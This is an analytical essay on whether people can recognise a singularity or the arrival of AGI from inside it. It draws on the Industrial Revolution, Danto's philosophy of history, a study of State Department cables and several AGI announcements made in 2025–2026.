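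The most serious objection is to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. People can't adapt to something that kills them, and they may not be able to adapt to competitors who are far better than they are at everything. Critics gave the example of chess, where a human and a machine playing together could beat a machine alone for a while, until the human stopped adding anything. Altman treats AI as the latest of many tools that people have absorbed, but that history may not apply if AI becomes better at making decisions than its users. The objection suggests that a manageable beginning would be weak evidence that the rest would be manageable, though it doesn't show that the singularity would feel extraordinary from the first day.

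Altman also has an interest in reassuring people. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and noted that his essay's title makes superintelligence sound manageable, even mundane. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) took his central thesis to be that AI is all upside. That is a little unfair, since he predicts the loss of whole classes of jobs and says nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. Even so, the head of an AI company benefits if customers and investors believe his product will change everything and regulators believe nobody needs to panic, and the essay encourages both beliefs. Altman may still be right, but his interest is a reason to look for support from people who have less to gain.

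Altman's tone changed during 2026. In February he told an audience in New Delhi that the world was not prepared and called the pace "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). In July he said that we were now in the singularity, but still denied that there had been any single tipping point. Yet he also called this "one of those decisive periods" when the curve could go one way or another, according to The News' *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’*. That is hard to reconcile with a smooth curve on which every point looks the same.

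By September Altman wanted companies to slow, but not stop, the development of the most advanced models, so that their abilities would not outpace people's ability to understand and control them. He said that even a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. *The Gentle Singularity* had ended with the hope that humanity would pass through superintelligence "uneventfully". Ordinary life could still feel manageable while the people building the systems struggled to control them. This may be closer to what Altman now believes, though he has not said so.

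His view is also hard to test. If a singularity can begin while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal, then, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, people could treat each new AI ability as another sign that it has arrived. A quiet week isn't evidence for or against the claim, since it fits his view but is also what we would expect if there were no singularity. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, argued that Altman's July remark was really a claim about a word, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives who made such announcements had defined what they meant. Without a definition, no observation would make Altman withdraw the claim.

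### Bored, unsurprised or unaware

The journalist Annalee Newitz suggested that a singularity might also feel ordinary because people have been expecting it for so long. When Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's surveillance in 2013, Newitz was struck by how little the news shocked people, many of whom said they had known all along. Vinge had told Newitz that a singularity would be as obvious as mountains rising where there had been ocean. In Gizmodo's *This Is What It Feels Like to Pass Through A Singularity*, Newitz replied that people who had dreamed of those mountains for long enough might not be surprised when they came, "because we always figured those mountains would show up one day".

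The Snowden case supports only part of this. Expectation made the revelations less surprising, but people still noticed them, and they became the story of the year, as Newitz says. Expecting something in general also does not always prepare people for the particular case. Decades of talk about thinking machines did not prepare the Go champion Lee Sedol for losing to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Pesce recounts that Lee later gave up the game, saying that his reason for playing had vanished.

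People can also know that something enormous is happening and be bored by it. Some who expect a takeoff of about two years think that nobody can stay excited for more than a few weeks, so most people would feel much as they usually do for much of the most important period in history. Others expect those years to be exhausting, with new tools and dangers arriving faster than anyone could deal with them. Both sides could be right about different people, or about the same person on different days. Soldiers often describe war as long boredom broken by moments of terror, and they know they are at war even when they are bored.

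The familiar feeling that Altman predicts would not do much to stop people from recognizing a singularity while living through it. Kelly's claim that nobody inside could perceive the change would be a serious obstacle if true, but his arguments for it are weak. Newitz raises a more practical problem. People who imagine a singularity that is always near and never here may miss a different event while watching for the one they imagined. Newitz thought that in 2013 these people were so worried about strangers seeing into their private lives that they overlooked a change in public life, where governments were gaining the power to decide what everyone's data meant.

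## The view that it has already happened, and the Industrial Revolution as a test

Cosma Shalizi, the statistician whom Alan Jacobs was answering, thinks that people waiting for a singularity have already had one. In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he identified it with the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and said it was over by the end of 1918. (In physics, a past light-cone is the set of all events that could have affected a given moment.)

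Shalizi lists what people expect from a singularity and argues that the Industrial Revolution had all of it. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to extrapolate its course. The change disoriented people and altered their surroundings, minds and societies. Old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people embraced the fusion of humans and machines. Vast systems for processing information and controlling people emerged and spread across more and more of the world. He counts the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy as such systems.

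Some of the ticked items fit the Industrial Revolution only loosely. A mill hand who had to keep pace with a spinning machine, for example, had not literally fused with it. The biggest difference from a singularity is that nobody in the nineteenth century built or met a mind smarter than a human one. Shalizi concedes that his markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". A reader commenting on Jacobs's reply in The New Atlantis quoted Vinge's view that, without superhumanity, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

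The Industrial Revolution was not a singularity by Vinge's definition, but it is probably the best candidate in recorded history under the broader one, which requires only that earlier experience stop being a guide. The comparison is useful under either definition because people who lived through it left books, speeches and petitions that historians can use to check what they noticed.

The economic historian Brad DeLong agreed with Shalizi. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), he points out that for almost all of history most people farmed, spun, dug and carried. In the richest countries only a small and shrinking share still do, and most of them do it by controlling machines. Before 1800 an economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at the beginning, so a historian had to cover about 500 years to show any change. Since about 1750 economic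 change has been fast enough to drive the history of a single century.

DeLong and Shalizi both place the singularity in the past, but even with hindsight they put its end about ninety years apart. DeLong describes one stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and another from 1870 to 2010, which set the pattern for the future. In a 2022 RealClearPolicy interview, *The Economist Who Knows the Miracle Is Over*, he said that "as of 1870, things have not really changed that much for most people". In 2013 he estimated that at least a quarter of the world's people still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had.

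### What the classical economists missed

The historian E. A. Wrigley thinks that hardly anybody noticed the Industrial Revolution at the time. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), he writes that an ordinary man in the 1790s would have known all about the revolution in France, but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through another one at home, which later generations would consider more important. According to Wrigley, the three great economists of the period, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, were equally unaware of it and dismissed the possibility of such a change.

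They had a good argument. Production needs labour, capital and land, and nobody can make more land. In an economy that gets its food, fuel and most of its raw materials from plants and animals, more woollen cloth means more pasture for sheep, and more iron means more trees to burn as charcoal. Growth therefore pushes farmers onto poorer soil or makes them work good soil harder. Either way, each extra worker or pound of capital yields less than the one before, until growth stops. Ricardo thought the laws of nature made this permanent.

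Britain escaped by using coal, and part of the evidence was there long before Smith wrote. Wrigley's figures on VoxEU show that by 1700 coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales, and that about half of the merchant fleet, by tonnage, was carrying it down the east coast. But until engineers built an effective steam engine, coal could supply only heat, and motion still had to come from muscles, wind and water.

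Historians disagree about how much Smith missed. At a conference in Glasgow for the bicentenary of *The Wealth of Nations*, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger said that Smith was totally unaware of the technological changes around him. Kindleberger (1984), in *The Adam Smith Address: Was Adam Smith a Monetarist or a Keynesian?*, recalls that two critics protested strongly, and the paper's references identify them as Asa Briggs and R. M. Hartwell. Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, also finds no sign that Smith was aware of what was coming, although James Watt, who later transformed the steam engine, worked at Glasgow University from 1756 to 1765. Smith was a professor there for most of that time.

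When Smith published his book in 1776, there was little steam power to see. Until the 1780s, according to *The Steam Revolution* (2021), people used steam engines almost entirely to pump water, mostly out of mines in the countryside. Smith did notice technical progress in at least one trade. He thought the price of watches might have fallen by as much as 95% in a century. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda tested this using the values of more than 3,200 stolen watches from trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1685 and 1810. The real price of nearly every kind fell by 1.3% a year, according to Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. That is about 73% over a century, less than Smith's figure but still a very large fall.

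Ricardo had more evidence, since he published his *Principles* in 1817, after cotton mills had spread across Lancashire. In 1821 he added a chapter conceding that machinery could harm workers, so it is too strong to call him unaware. But he wrongly expected rising rents to absorb any gains. Over the following decades, rents fell by half as a share of national income, according to *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (North, 1981). Malthus similarly expected population growth to keep wages near subsistence.

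These are mainly failures of prediction. Karl Marx, writing a generation later, recognised the transformation but wrongly expected that the lot of workers would not improve. Their real wages then rose dramatically. Some historians of economics doubt that the earlier writers were as gloomy as Wrigley suggests. On their reading, the classical economists saw growth as the natural state of a capitalist economy, and put the end of growth so far off that it may have been only a theoretical device.

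North's other defence is that there was less to notice than people now suppose. Britain had large towns, large factories and working steam engines before the industrial revolution began. The number of farm workers was still rising, so farming would not have looked like an industry in decline. He thinks the real break came in the second half of the nineteenth century, when inventors began to depend on science. Even then, new technology could spread slowly. Watt's engine dates from the eighteenth century, but in 1880 sailing ships still carried most of the world's bulk cargo.

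### How slow the growth was

Modern estimates of British growth support North. The standard figures in the 1960s, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, showed income per head growing by about 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised this down to about 0.5%, and they put growth between 1760 and 1800 at less than 0.2%. Their estimates were lower partly because they gave less weight to cotton, which had grown far faster than the rest of industry. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later reconstructed output back to 1270 and put average growth per head at around 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1870.

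Income doubles in 44 years at 1.6% annual growth, well within a lifetime, but takes about 140 years at 0.5%. On the Crafts–Harley figures, someone who was twenty in 1800 would have seen average income rise by about a sixth by the age of fifty. A bad harvest or a war could easily hide a change of that size. Crafts also estimated that output per worker grew by 0.78% a year from 1780 to 1860, and he found that a significant part of this growth came from a few modern sectors, such as cotton, iron and railways.

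In *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, the historian Donald Coleman (1989) complained that historians of growth had reduced a revolution to an evolution, using only the contemporary evidence that they could turn into statistics. If the period really was a new departure in human history, he thought, historians should also pay attention to how people reacted to it. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong, because an average can barely move while a few industries and towns change beyond recognition.

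Energy use moved much more than income did. The table uses Wrigley's figures, in terajoules a year, with coal's share worked out from them.

| Decade | Energy from coal | Energy from all sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 6,930 | 65,130 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 84,000 | 168,940 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 140,810 | 230,850 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 408,680 | 517,080 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,689,100 | 1,835,300 | 92% |

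In the fifty years after 1750 the energy from coal nearly tripled, and in the next fifty it quadrupled. Anyone with this table in 1810 would have had good reason to doubt that the supply of land still limited the economy, but scholars compiled the data only recently. Population growth caused part of the acceleration. Coal use per head roughly doubled every half-century for three centuries, including during the industrial revolution. This is the steady exponential Kelly had in mind, in which no date stands out.

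### A longer working year

Average income is a poor measure of how people spent their days. In *Time and Work in England 1750–1830* (2000), the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth studied this using witness statements from criminal trials. Witnesses often told the court when they had seen or heard something and what they had been doing at the time, such as working or walking home. Voth collected more than 2,800 such statements from the Old Bailey and from courts in the north of England.

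He treated each statement as a random observation of somebody's day. He estimated when people usually started and stopped work by counting how many witnesses were working at each hour. He then compared days of the week and calendar dates to identify which days they took off. From these, he calculated the length of the working year.

The working year rose from around 2,600 hours in about 1760 to more than 3,000 by 1830, an increase of at least a fifth. The working day changed little, at roughly eleven hours, but people worked on more days. In the middle of the eighteenth century, many Londoners took Monday as a second day of rest, a custom known as Saint Monday, and kept many old religious holidays. By 1800, people worked on Mondays much as they did on other weekdays.

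The estimates are rough, because people who witness crimes are not a random sample of the population and each of them describes only one moment of one day. But if Voth is about right, most of the growth in income came from people working more. On the Crafts–Harley figures, income per head rose by about a quarter between 1760 and 1830, and the working year grew by nearly as much.

Annual working hours rose by 500 over seventy years, or about seven hours each year, which nobody would notice from one year to the next. But a craftsman would have noticed losing his free Mondays. He would have had little reason to connect this with spinning machines in Lancashire, and London had few factories, so it is unclear how far the two were connected.

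### The people who noticed

Some people in the textile districts noticed almost at once. In 1779 crowds in Lancashire attacked spinning machines and the mills that housed them. In 1786 woollen workers around Leeds published a petition against machines for scribbling, an early stage in preparing wool. They had counted 170 of these machines in the area and calculated that each did as much work in twelve hours as ten men could do by hand. They also asked how the men thrown out of work were to feed their families, and what trade their children should learn.

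The Luddites, who broke machines, came later, mainly between 1811 and 1813, among stocking makers in Nottinghamshire, cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire. Handloom weavers had done well at first, because machine spinning gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Their earnings then fell from over twenty shillings a week in good years around 1805 to well under ten by the 1820s, so they could tell without any estimate of national income that something had gone badly wrong. Power looms ended the trade over the following decades.

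Educated observers soon noticed the change, which counts against Wrigley's view. Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, traces public fascination with the cotton mills to the 1780s. In 1789 the journalist William Combe wrote that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, which could spin more than 4,000 threads at once powered by a single water wheel, had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". He already described the change as national, although it was happening mostly in a few counties.

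Others saw the social effects. Thomas Percival, a doctor in Manchester, was pressing for better conditions in the mills by 1796, and Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802. In 1812 the poet Robert Southey claimed that the character of the poor had changed very little between the Reformation and about 1770. Since then, he wrote, a "tremendous change" had affected every class, mostly for the worse, and he named improved machinery as one of its chief causes. Most textbooks still date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about the same time.

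Many people doubted that Britain's industrial growth would last. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and some feared that the war had inflated its manufacturing. The slumps of the late 1810s seemed to prove them right. Hardy argues that people could look back over fifty years and see a lasting transformation only when the economy recovered in the early 1820s. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone who had left the country before 1792 and now returned would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered". Two years later he backed a campaign for a statue of James Watt in Westminster Abbey, an honour that no inventor had received before.

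Wrigley could correctly reply that a poet, a journalist and a prime minister are not the man in the street, but he gives no evidence of what the man in the street thought either. Opinion probably varied from place to place. Hardy notes that the story of a sudden revolution fits Manchester well but Birmingham badly, because Birmingham's industries were older.

People who noticed the Industrial Revolution as it happened also exaggerated it. They concentrated on cotton and steam, and Hardy suspects that they lost sight of the gradual growth of manufacturing over earlier centuries, which Smith and others had recognised. Although Smith supposedly missed the Industrial Revolution, his view on this point was closer to Crafts and Harley's than was the view of people amazed by the mills.

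### The name came from abroad

The phrase "industrial revolution" appeared in France in the 1820s. Coleman explains that people compared changes in manufacturing to the French revolutions of 1789 and 1830, and writers applied "révolution industrielle" to places such as the textile town of Rouen. Most of them meant it figuratively. In 1837 the economist Adolphe Blanqui used it for England, and in 1839 the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne devoted a chapter to it, in which he wrote that the English revolution took definite form in 1770.

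Friedrich Engels treated the Industrial Revolution as a historical event. He came to Manchester in late 1842, aged 22, to work for his father's firm, and in 1845 he published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in German. He called it "well-known" that steam and the textile machines had caused an industrial revolution, which he thought as important for England as the political revolution had been for France. He was not a neutral witness, because he had decided before he arrived that England would have a great social revolution. He also relied heavily on Peter Gaskell, an English critic of the factories who had written in 1833 of "one of the most striking revolutions ever produced" in people's moral and social condition.

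In Britain the phrase hardly caught on for another forty years. John Stuart Mill used it in passing in 1848 to describe the effects of opening up foreign trade, and in later editions he toned down "a complete industrial revolution" to "a sort of industrial revolution". The historian Arnold Toynbee popularised it with lectures in Oxford in 1881 and 1882. They came out as a book in 1884, after his death and about fifty years after the usual end date of the Industrial Revolution.

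People can notice a change before they name it, so the late arrival of the phrase "Industrial Revolution" is poor evidence that the British took a century to notice. Coleman says they avoided the phrase because "revolution" reminded them of the violence in France and "industry" still usually meant hard work. Gaskell did not use the phrase but described nearly everything it would later cover.

### Which signals worked, and how late

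| Signal | Where it worked | When | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened livelihoods | Textile districts | By 1779 | Could not distinguish a local upheaval from a general one |
| Cotton output and trade figures | Commentators, then Parliament | 1780s, with wide agreement by the 1820s | Made the change look more sudden and more national than it was |
| Comparison with another country or an earlier time | Foreign writers, ministers | 1810s to 1840s | Needed distance, or decades of memory |
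| Economic theory | Marx's generation | 1840s | Had earlier ruled out lasting growth |
| Average income | Nobody at the time | Twentieth century | Barely moved before 1830 |

The earliest signal was also the most likely to raise a false alarm. London weavers destroyed mechanical looms in 1675, but the Industrial Revolution did not begin for another century. The Leeds petitioners were right about their own trade, but they could not have known from it that the rest of the economy would change too. People who waited for broader evidence avoided false alarms but recognized the change a generation later.

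They waited fairly similar lengths of time. Southey in 1812 looked back forty years, and Patrick Colquhoun, a statistician who wrote in 1814 of his "wonder and astonishment" at the progress of manufactures, looked back thirty. Liverpool also looked back thirty years, and in 1824 his colleague William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade, compared cotton exports with those of 1780. If people need thirty or forty years to become convinced that their world has changed, a ten-year AI takeoff would end before they agreed that it had started.

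But they may have needed a certain amount of change rather than a certain number of years. Britain's imports of raw cotton grew more than twentyfold between 1780 and the mid-1820s, and if that growth had taken five years, Parliament might have been convinced in five. The British case can't settle this, because the years and the growth came together. The best hint is that Combe saw a revolution in cotton, the fastest-growing industry, only about twenty years after Arkwright patented his machine, while nobody living through the much slower rise in average income noticed it.

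## The view that significance can only be judged afterwards

In 1789, William Combe wrote that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine had "portended" a revolution in British manufactures. His forecast came true, so historians now quote him as a perceptive witness. If the cotton trade had collapsed in the 1790s, the same sentence about the same machine would look like a journalist's exaggeration.

Some writers think that anyone who tries to judge a transformation from within has Combe's problem. In their view, people inside a singularity could see everything that was happening and still be unable to judge its significance, because that depends on events that have not happened yet. This differs from Kevin Kelly's claim that people inside a singularity could not perceive it.

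### The ideal chronicler

The American philosopher Arthur Danto set out the argument in an article in 1962 and a book in 1965. One of his examples is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". The sentence is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto called this a narrative sentence because it describes an event by referring to later ones. Historians use such sentences all the time.

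Better information at the time would not have helped people judge which events were significant. Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens and records all of it accurately. In 1618 the chronicler writes that some men in Prague have thrown some officials out of a window. Historians usually treat this incident as the start of the Thirty Years' War, which is the main reason anyone still remembers it, but the chronicler cannot yet know about the war. Likewise, the chronicler can record Isaac Newton's birth but not what he will go on to do.

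The logic is hard to fault, but it applies only to narrative sentences, and people can say a lot about their own time without them. "AI systems lead a quarter of the research at this company" is true or false on the day somebody says it. Sam Altman's 2025 statement that "the takeoff has started" is a narrative sentence, because nothing counts as the start of a takeoff unless the rest follows.

Danto's argument also concerns what people can know for certain. Somebody in 1618 who understood the alliances of central Europe might have judged that a long war was likely, and would have been right for good reasons. Recognising a singularity while living through it requires a correct judgement, not certainty, so Danto does not rule it out, although anyone who announces that one has started is still partly forecasting.

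### Missing events and missing ideas

The philosophy paper *What did Danto show?* accepts all of Danto's examples but denies that they reveal anything special about history. Biologists face the same difficulty. When a population of animals splits in two, nobody can tell whether a new species has begun until many generations later. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described biologists as "retrospectively crowning" the split once they know what followed.

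The paper also separates two reasons why people may have to wait. With the animals, the facts that would settle the question do not exist yet. In other cases the facts are available, but observers lack the idea they need to interpret them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales, examining the rocks for fossils. Neither noticed the scored rocks, perched boulders and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. By 1842 Darwin had learned to see these features as the work of ice, and he thought the signs were as plain as those of a house that had burned down.

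Either reason could apply to AI. Nobody in 2026 can know whether AI research will keep accelerating, because that depends on events that have not happened yet. People may also lack the right concept for what they are watching without realizing it, as Darwin did, even though they already have nine meanings of "singularity" and several of AGI.

In ordinary research, gathering more facts improves the chance of explaining an event. In Danto's cases, according to the paper, gathering more facts at the time adds nothing to the explanation people will later care about. The paper still considers this negligible in practice, because everyone already knows that some explanations must wait and that later ideas may overturn present ones. It argues that people should keep investigating anyway, since that is usually how they arrive at new ideas.

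This conclusion is reasonable for historians, who can wait. But the paper deals with explanation and deliberately leaves out prediction and intervention. A government deciding this year whether to restrict AI research needs both, and waiting could be harmful.

### Two million diplomatic cables

Danto's argument does not show how often people misjudge the importance of events. People immediately saw the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall as historic, and still do. To measure how common misjudgments are, the computational social scientist Duncan Watts, the historian Matthew Connelly and their colleagues studied cables between the US State Department and its embassies. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) describes the project.

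The researchers used 1,952,029 cables from 1973 to 1979. Most dealt with routine business such as officials' travel. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy. The researchers treated inclusion in that record as the measure of a cable's historical significance.

They then needed to know how important each cable had seemed to the people who sent it. Two historians familiar with the period helped them choose 22 labels that diplomats had attached to cables, such as a secrecy level or a mark that the president or secretary of state should read it. Each label added to or subtracted from a cable's score.

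The highest-scoring cables were about four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to enter the official record. Scientific American calls this a weak relationship, but it looks stronger given that the difference is about 45 times the average chance of selection, which was about 0.09%. Diplomats could tell which cables were more likely to matter, but nearly all the cables they marked as important turned out not to matter.

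The researchers also built a stand-in for the ideal chronicler, a machine-learning model that used the full text of the cables and all their labels. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and the historians' later choices, then tested it on the cables from 1979. The table compares its 1979 results with those of the diplomats' score. For each, the researchers chose the cut-off for calling a cable important that best balanced false alarms and misses.

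| Cables from 1979 | Diplomats' score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as important | 770 | 200 |
| Marked, and later chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Marked, but not chosen (false alarms) | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen, but not marked (misses) | 151 | 141 |

Historians later included in the record about one in 45 of the cables that the diplomats' score picked out, and one in seven of those the model picked out. Scientific American gives the diplomats' score 0.05 and the model 0.14 on a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect. Both methods missed more than four-fifths of the cables historians chose. Connelly blamed the diplomats' false alarms on "a kind of narcissism of the present".

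One of the model's misses illustrates Danto's point. The model gave nearly its lowest score to a cable about a State Department policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and administrative, and no other cable in the official record for those years resembled it. Historians included it because they knew how the gay rights movement had developed since.

The test has several weaknesses. The diplomats' labels told the recipient how to handle a cable, so a diplomat could mark a message urgent and secret without expecting anyone to care about it in fifty years. The sociologist Emily Erikson, who was not involved, pointed out that the official record depends on the subjective judgement of a few historians. The model also had an advantage that nobody had in 1979, because it was trained on choices that historians made decades later. A modern language model might interpret the cables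 much better, but its training data would probably include the outcome of the Iranian Revolution, so the test would no longer be fair.

### From single cables to long transformations

A cable describes a moment, whereas a singularity might last for years, so the result applies only partly. The task in the experiment was hard largely because there were so many unimportant cables. When the researchers used equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, the diplomats' score reached 0.86 on the same measure (calling every cable important would have scored 0.67). With fifty unchosen cables for each chosen one, it fell to 0.33. Somebody who asks whether AI is historic is comparing it with perhaps a few dozen other technologies that people have called revolutionary, rather than searching through two million candidates. That is closer to the easier versions of the test, though the researchers did not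 try it on technologies.

The cables also suggest that people are better at recognising large developments than at predicting which documents about them historians will print. Of the ten cables with the highest scores for importance at the time, eight concerned major events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. Of the 200 cables the model chose, 173 were false alarms, but 83 of those were about the same subjects as the cables it got right. More than half of its choices were therefore on subjects that historians cared about.

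People living through a long process can also change their minds about it as it goes on. Nobody in 1618 could have known that a thirty-year war had begun, but by 1638 anyone could have known that the war had lasted twenty years. They would have recognised it while it was still going on, without knowing its final length or what it would be called. Danto's argument is strongest for the first day of a transformation and weakens as more of the transformation passes into the past.

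If people could judge a takeoff's significance within five years, they could therefore recognize a ten-year takeoff before it ended. The British needed thirty or forty years to agree about the Industrial Revolution, but that change was much slower. If Chan and colleagues are right that AI research could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, a judgement that can only be made afterwards might still come the following year.

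Waiting also does not guarantee agreement. Historians still argue about where one event stops and the next begins, and some treat the two world wars as parts of a single conflict. Even DeLong and Shalizi, who agree that the singularity is behind us, disagree about when it ended. If a person in 2026 waits for historians to settle the matter before judging it, they may never reach a judgment.

### AGI as a verdict on the past

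The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument about AGI that is much like Danto's. In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it would not be obvious when somebody had built it.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because an explosion leaves no doubt that the bomb works, and because the weapon changed the war and then world politics almost at once. AI companies talk about AGI as if it would be similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no level of ability at which an AI system suddenly becomes different in kind. They expect its effects to come only as people adopt it, a process that took decades for electricity and computers. They also distinguish capability from power. How much harm a system can do depends partly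 on the access people give it, so they see no level of ability at which humans lose control.

Declaring that AGI has arrived requires a definition of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor find a serious flaw in each of the usual kinds. Some definitions, including the one about economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter, rely on a system's effects on the world. They like the aim but point out that no laboratory could test for these effects, which depend on how people use the system as well as on the system itself. An AI might know enough to replace a medical researcher, but it could not do the job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which they should not. People could apply such a definition with confidence only after the slow spread of the technology was over.

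Other definitions concern what goes on inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers struggle to observe this directly. When they test behaviour instead, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, machines pass without the inner qualities the researchers were looking for. AI is also far better than people at some things and worse than a toddler at others, so it could transform the economy long before it thought like a human in every respect.

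The most common definitions use test scores. Developers then work to raise the scores, and their systems may do well on the tests without being much use elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect, because its effects are still undecided on the day of its release. In Danto's terms, "this model was the first AGI" is a narrative sentence. Whether it is true depends on later events, just as later events determine whether one of Dennett's splitting populations has founded a species.

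However, this conclusion depends on caring mainly about effects. Someone who defines AGI by abilities could check for it on the day a system comes out. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed comparing AI with a representative sample of adults on ten mental abilities, including memory, attention and social understanding, and calling a system AGI only if it at least matches the median adult on all ten. Such a test might be hard to build, and a system might pass it without changing the world. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people would not learn what they want to know from the result.

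In September 2025 they went further, writing in their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology, that people would not necessarily know whether AGI had been built "even post facto". They blamed both the vagueness of the concept and poor measurement. If they are right, hindsight may not be enough either, because even historians with a complete record would have to decide what "AGI" meant.

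Yet Narayanan and Kapoor do not wait for hindsight when they judge AI as a whole. In a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, later published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan called AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. He was a little more cautious in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, where he said "perhaps" and expected the effects to take decades. Judging by these remarks, he already believes he is living in the early part of a transformation as large as any in modern history, and denies only that it will arrive on a particular day.

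### People who said that AGI had arrived

Several prominent people have announced AGI since the spring of 2025, which gives some evidence on whether people would recognize it. When OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and run code as part of its reasoning, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. The business professor Ethan Mollick called o3 a "jagged" AGI, meaning its abilities were very uneven. Other people thought it was at best a small improvement.

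Narayanan and Kapoor did not think Cowen was crazy. They imagined a much better system of the same design that could, for instance, beat any human at chess by downloading and running a chess program. It would arguably satisfy some definitions of AGI, but it would still fail at many real tasks and could not learn a new skill from experience without retraining. They guessed that people disagreed about o3 because they had different kinds of work in mind. Someone who wanted help with research might consider it AGI, while someone who wanted to book a holiday might not.

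In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman's unusual test was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Huang quickly added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, Huang put the chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia at zero. A separate team, using a framework that covers ten abilities, had given GPT-5, OpenAI's best model of August 2025, a score of 57%, where 100% would mean matching a well-educated adult.

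The third announcement came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said that people could eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI. He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left others to decide whether Astra qualified. Fortune (2026) reports that he linked the new era to the model's ability to operate a computer as a person does, which was still not a normal part of most people's work.

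Brockman's claim was partly a prediction of what people would conclude in hindsight. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read it as a claim about history, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era although it could not do most of what phones do today. His own verdict was "proto-AGI". Such a claim is safe to make because nobody can refute it at the time. But it requires picking the one item among many that later historians will choose, and the diplomats' labels turned out to be a poor guide to that. There will be many more models, and historians who agree that the AGI era began in the 2020s might still date it from a different one.

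ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, declined to call Astra AGI. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released that July, scored 30%. Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's internal reasoning from one step to the next, according to Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, which agrees with what Narayanan and Kapoor say about tests. Astra's score also differed by 37 points between the two set-ups, which makes it a poor basis for announcing a new era.

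Goldstuck suggested that if OpenAI believed Astra was AGI, it could have demonstrated this better by letting the model run the press briefing and answer questions about itself.

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found a more telling omission in the launch materials for Astra, which did not include a result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. GDPval covers 44 occupations and comes closer than OpenAI's other tests to the definition of AGI in its charter. The author accepts that a high score would not have proved AGI and that the missing score does not disprove it.

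Money also affects who makes these announcements, and when. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, and Brockman was launching a product. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 that AI companies had enormous incentives to declare some future system to be AGI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought this had now happened. He wrote in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. Cowen had no comparable product to sell, so his judgement deserves more weight in this respect, but it was also the earliest and concerned the weakest of the systems.

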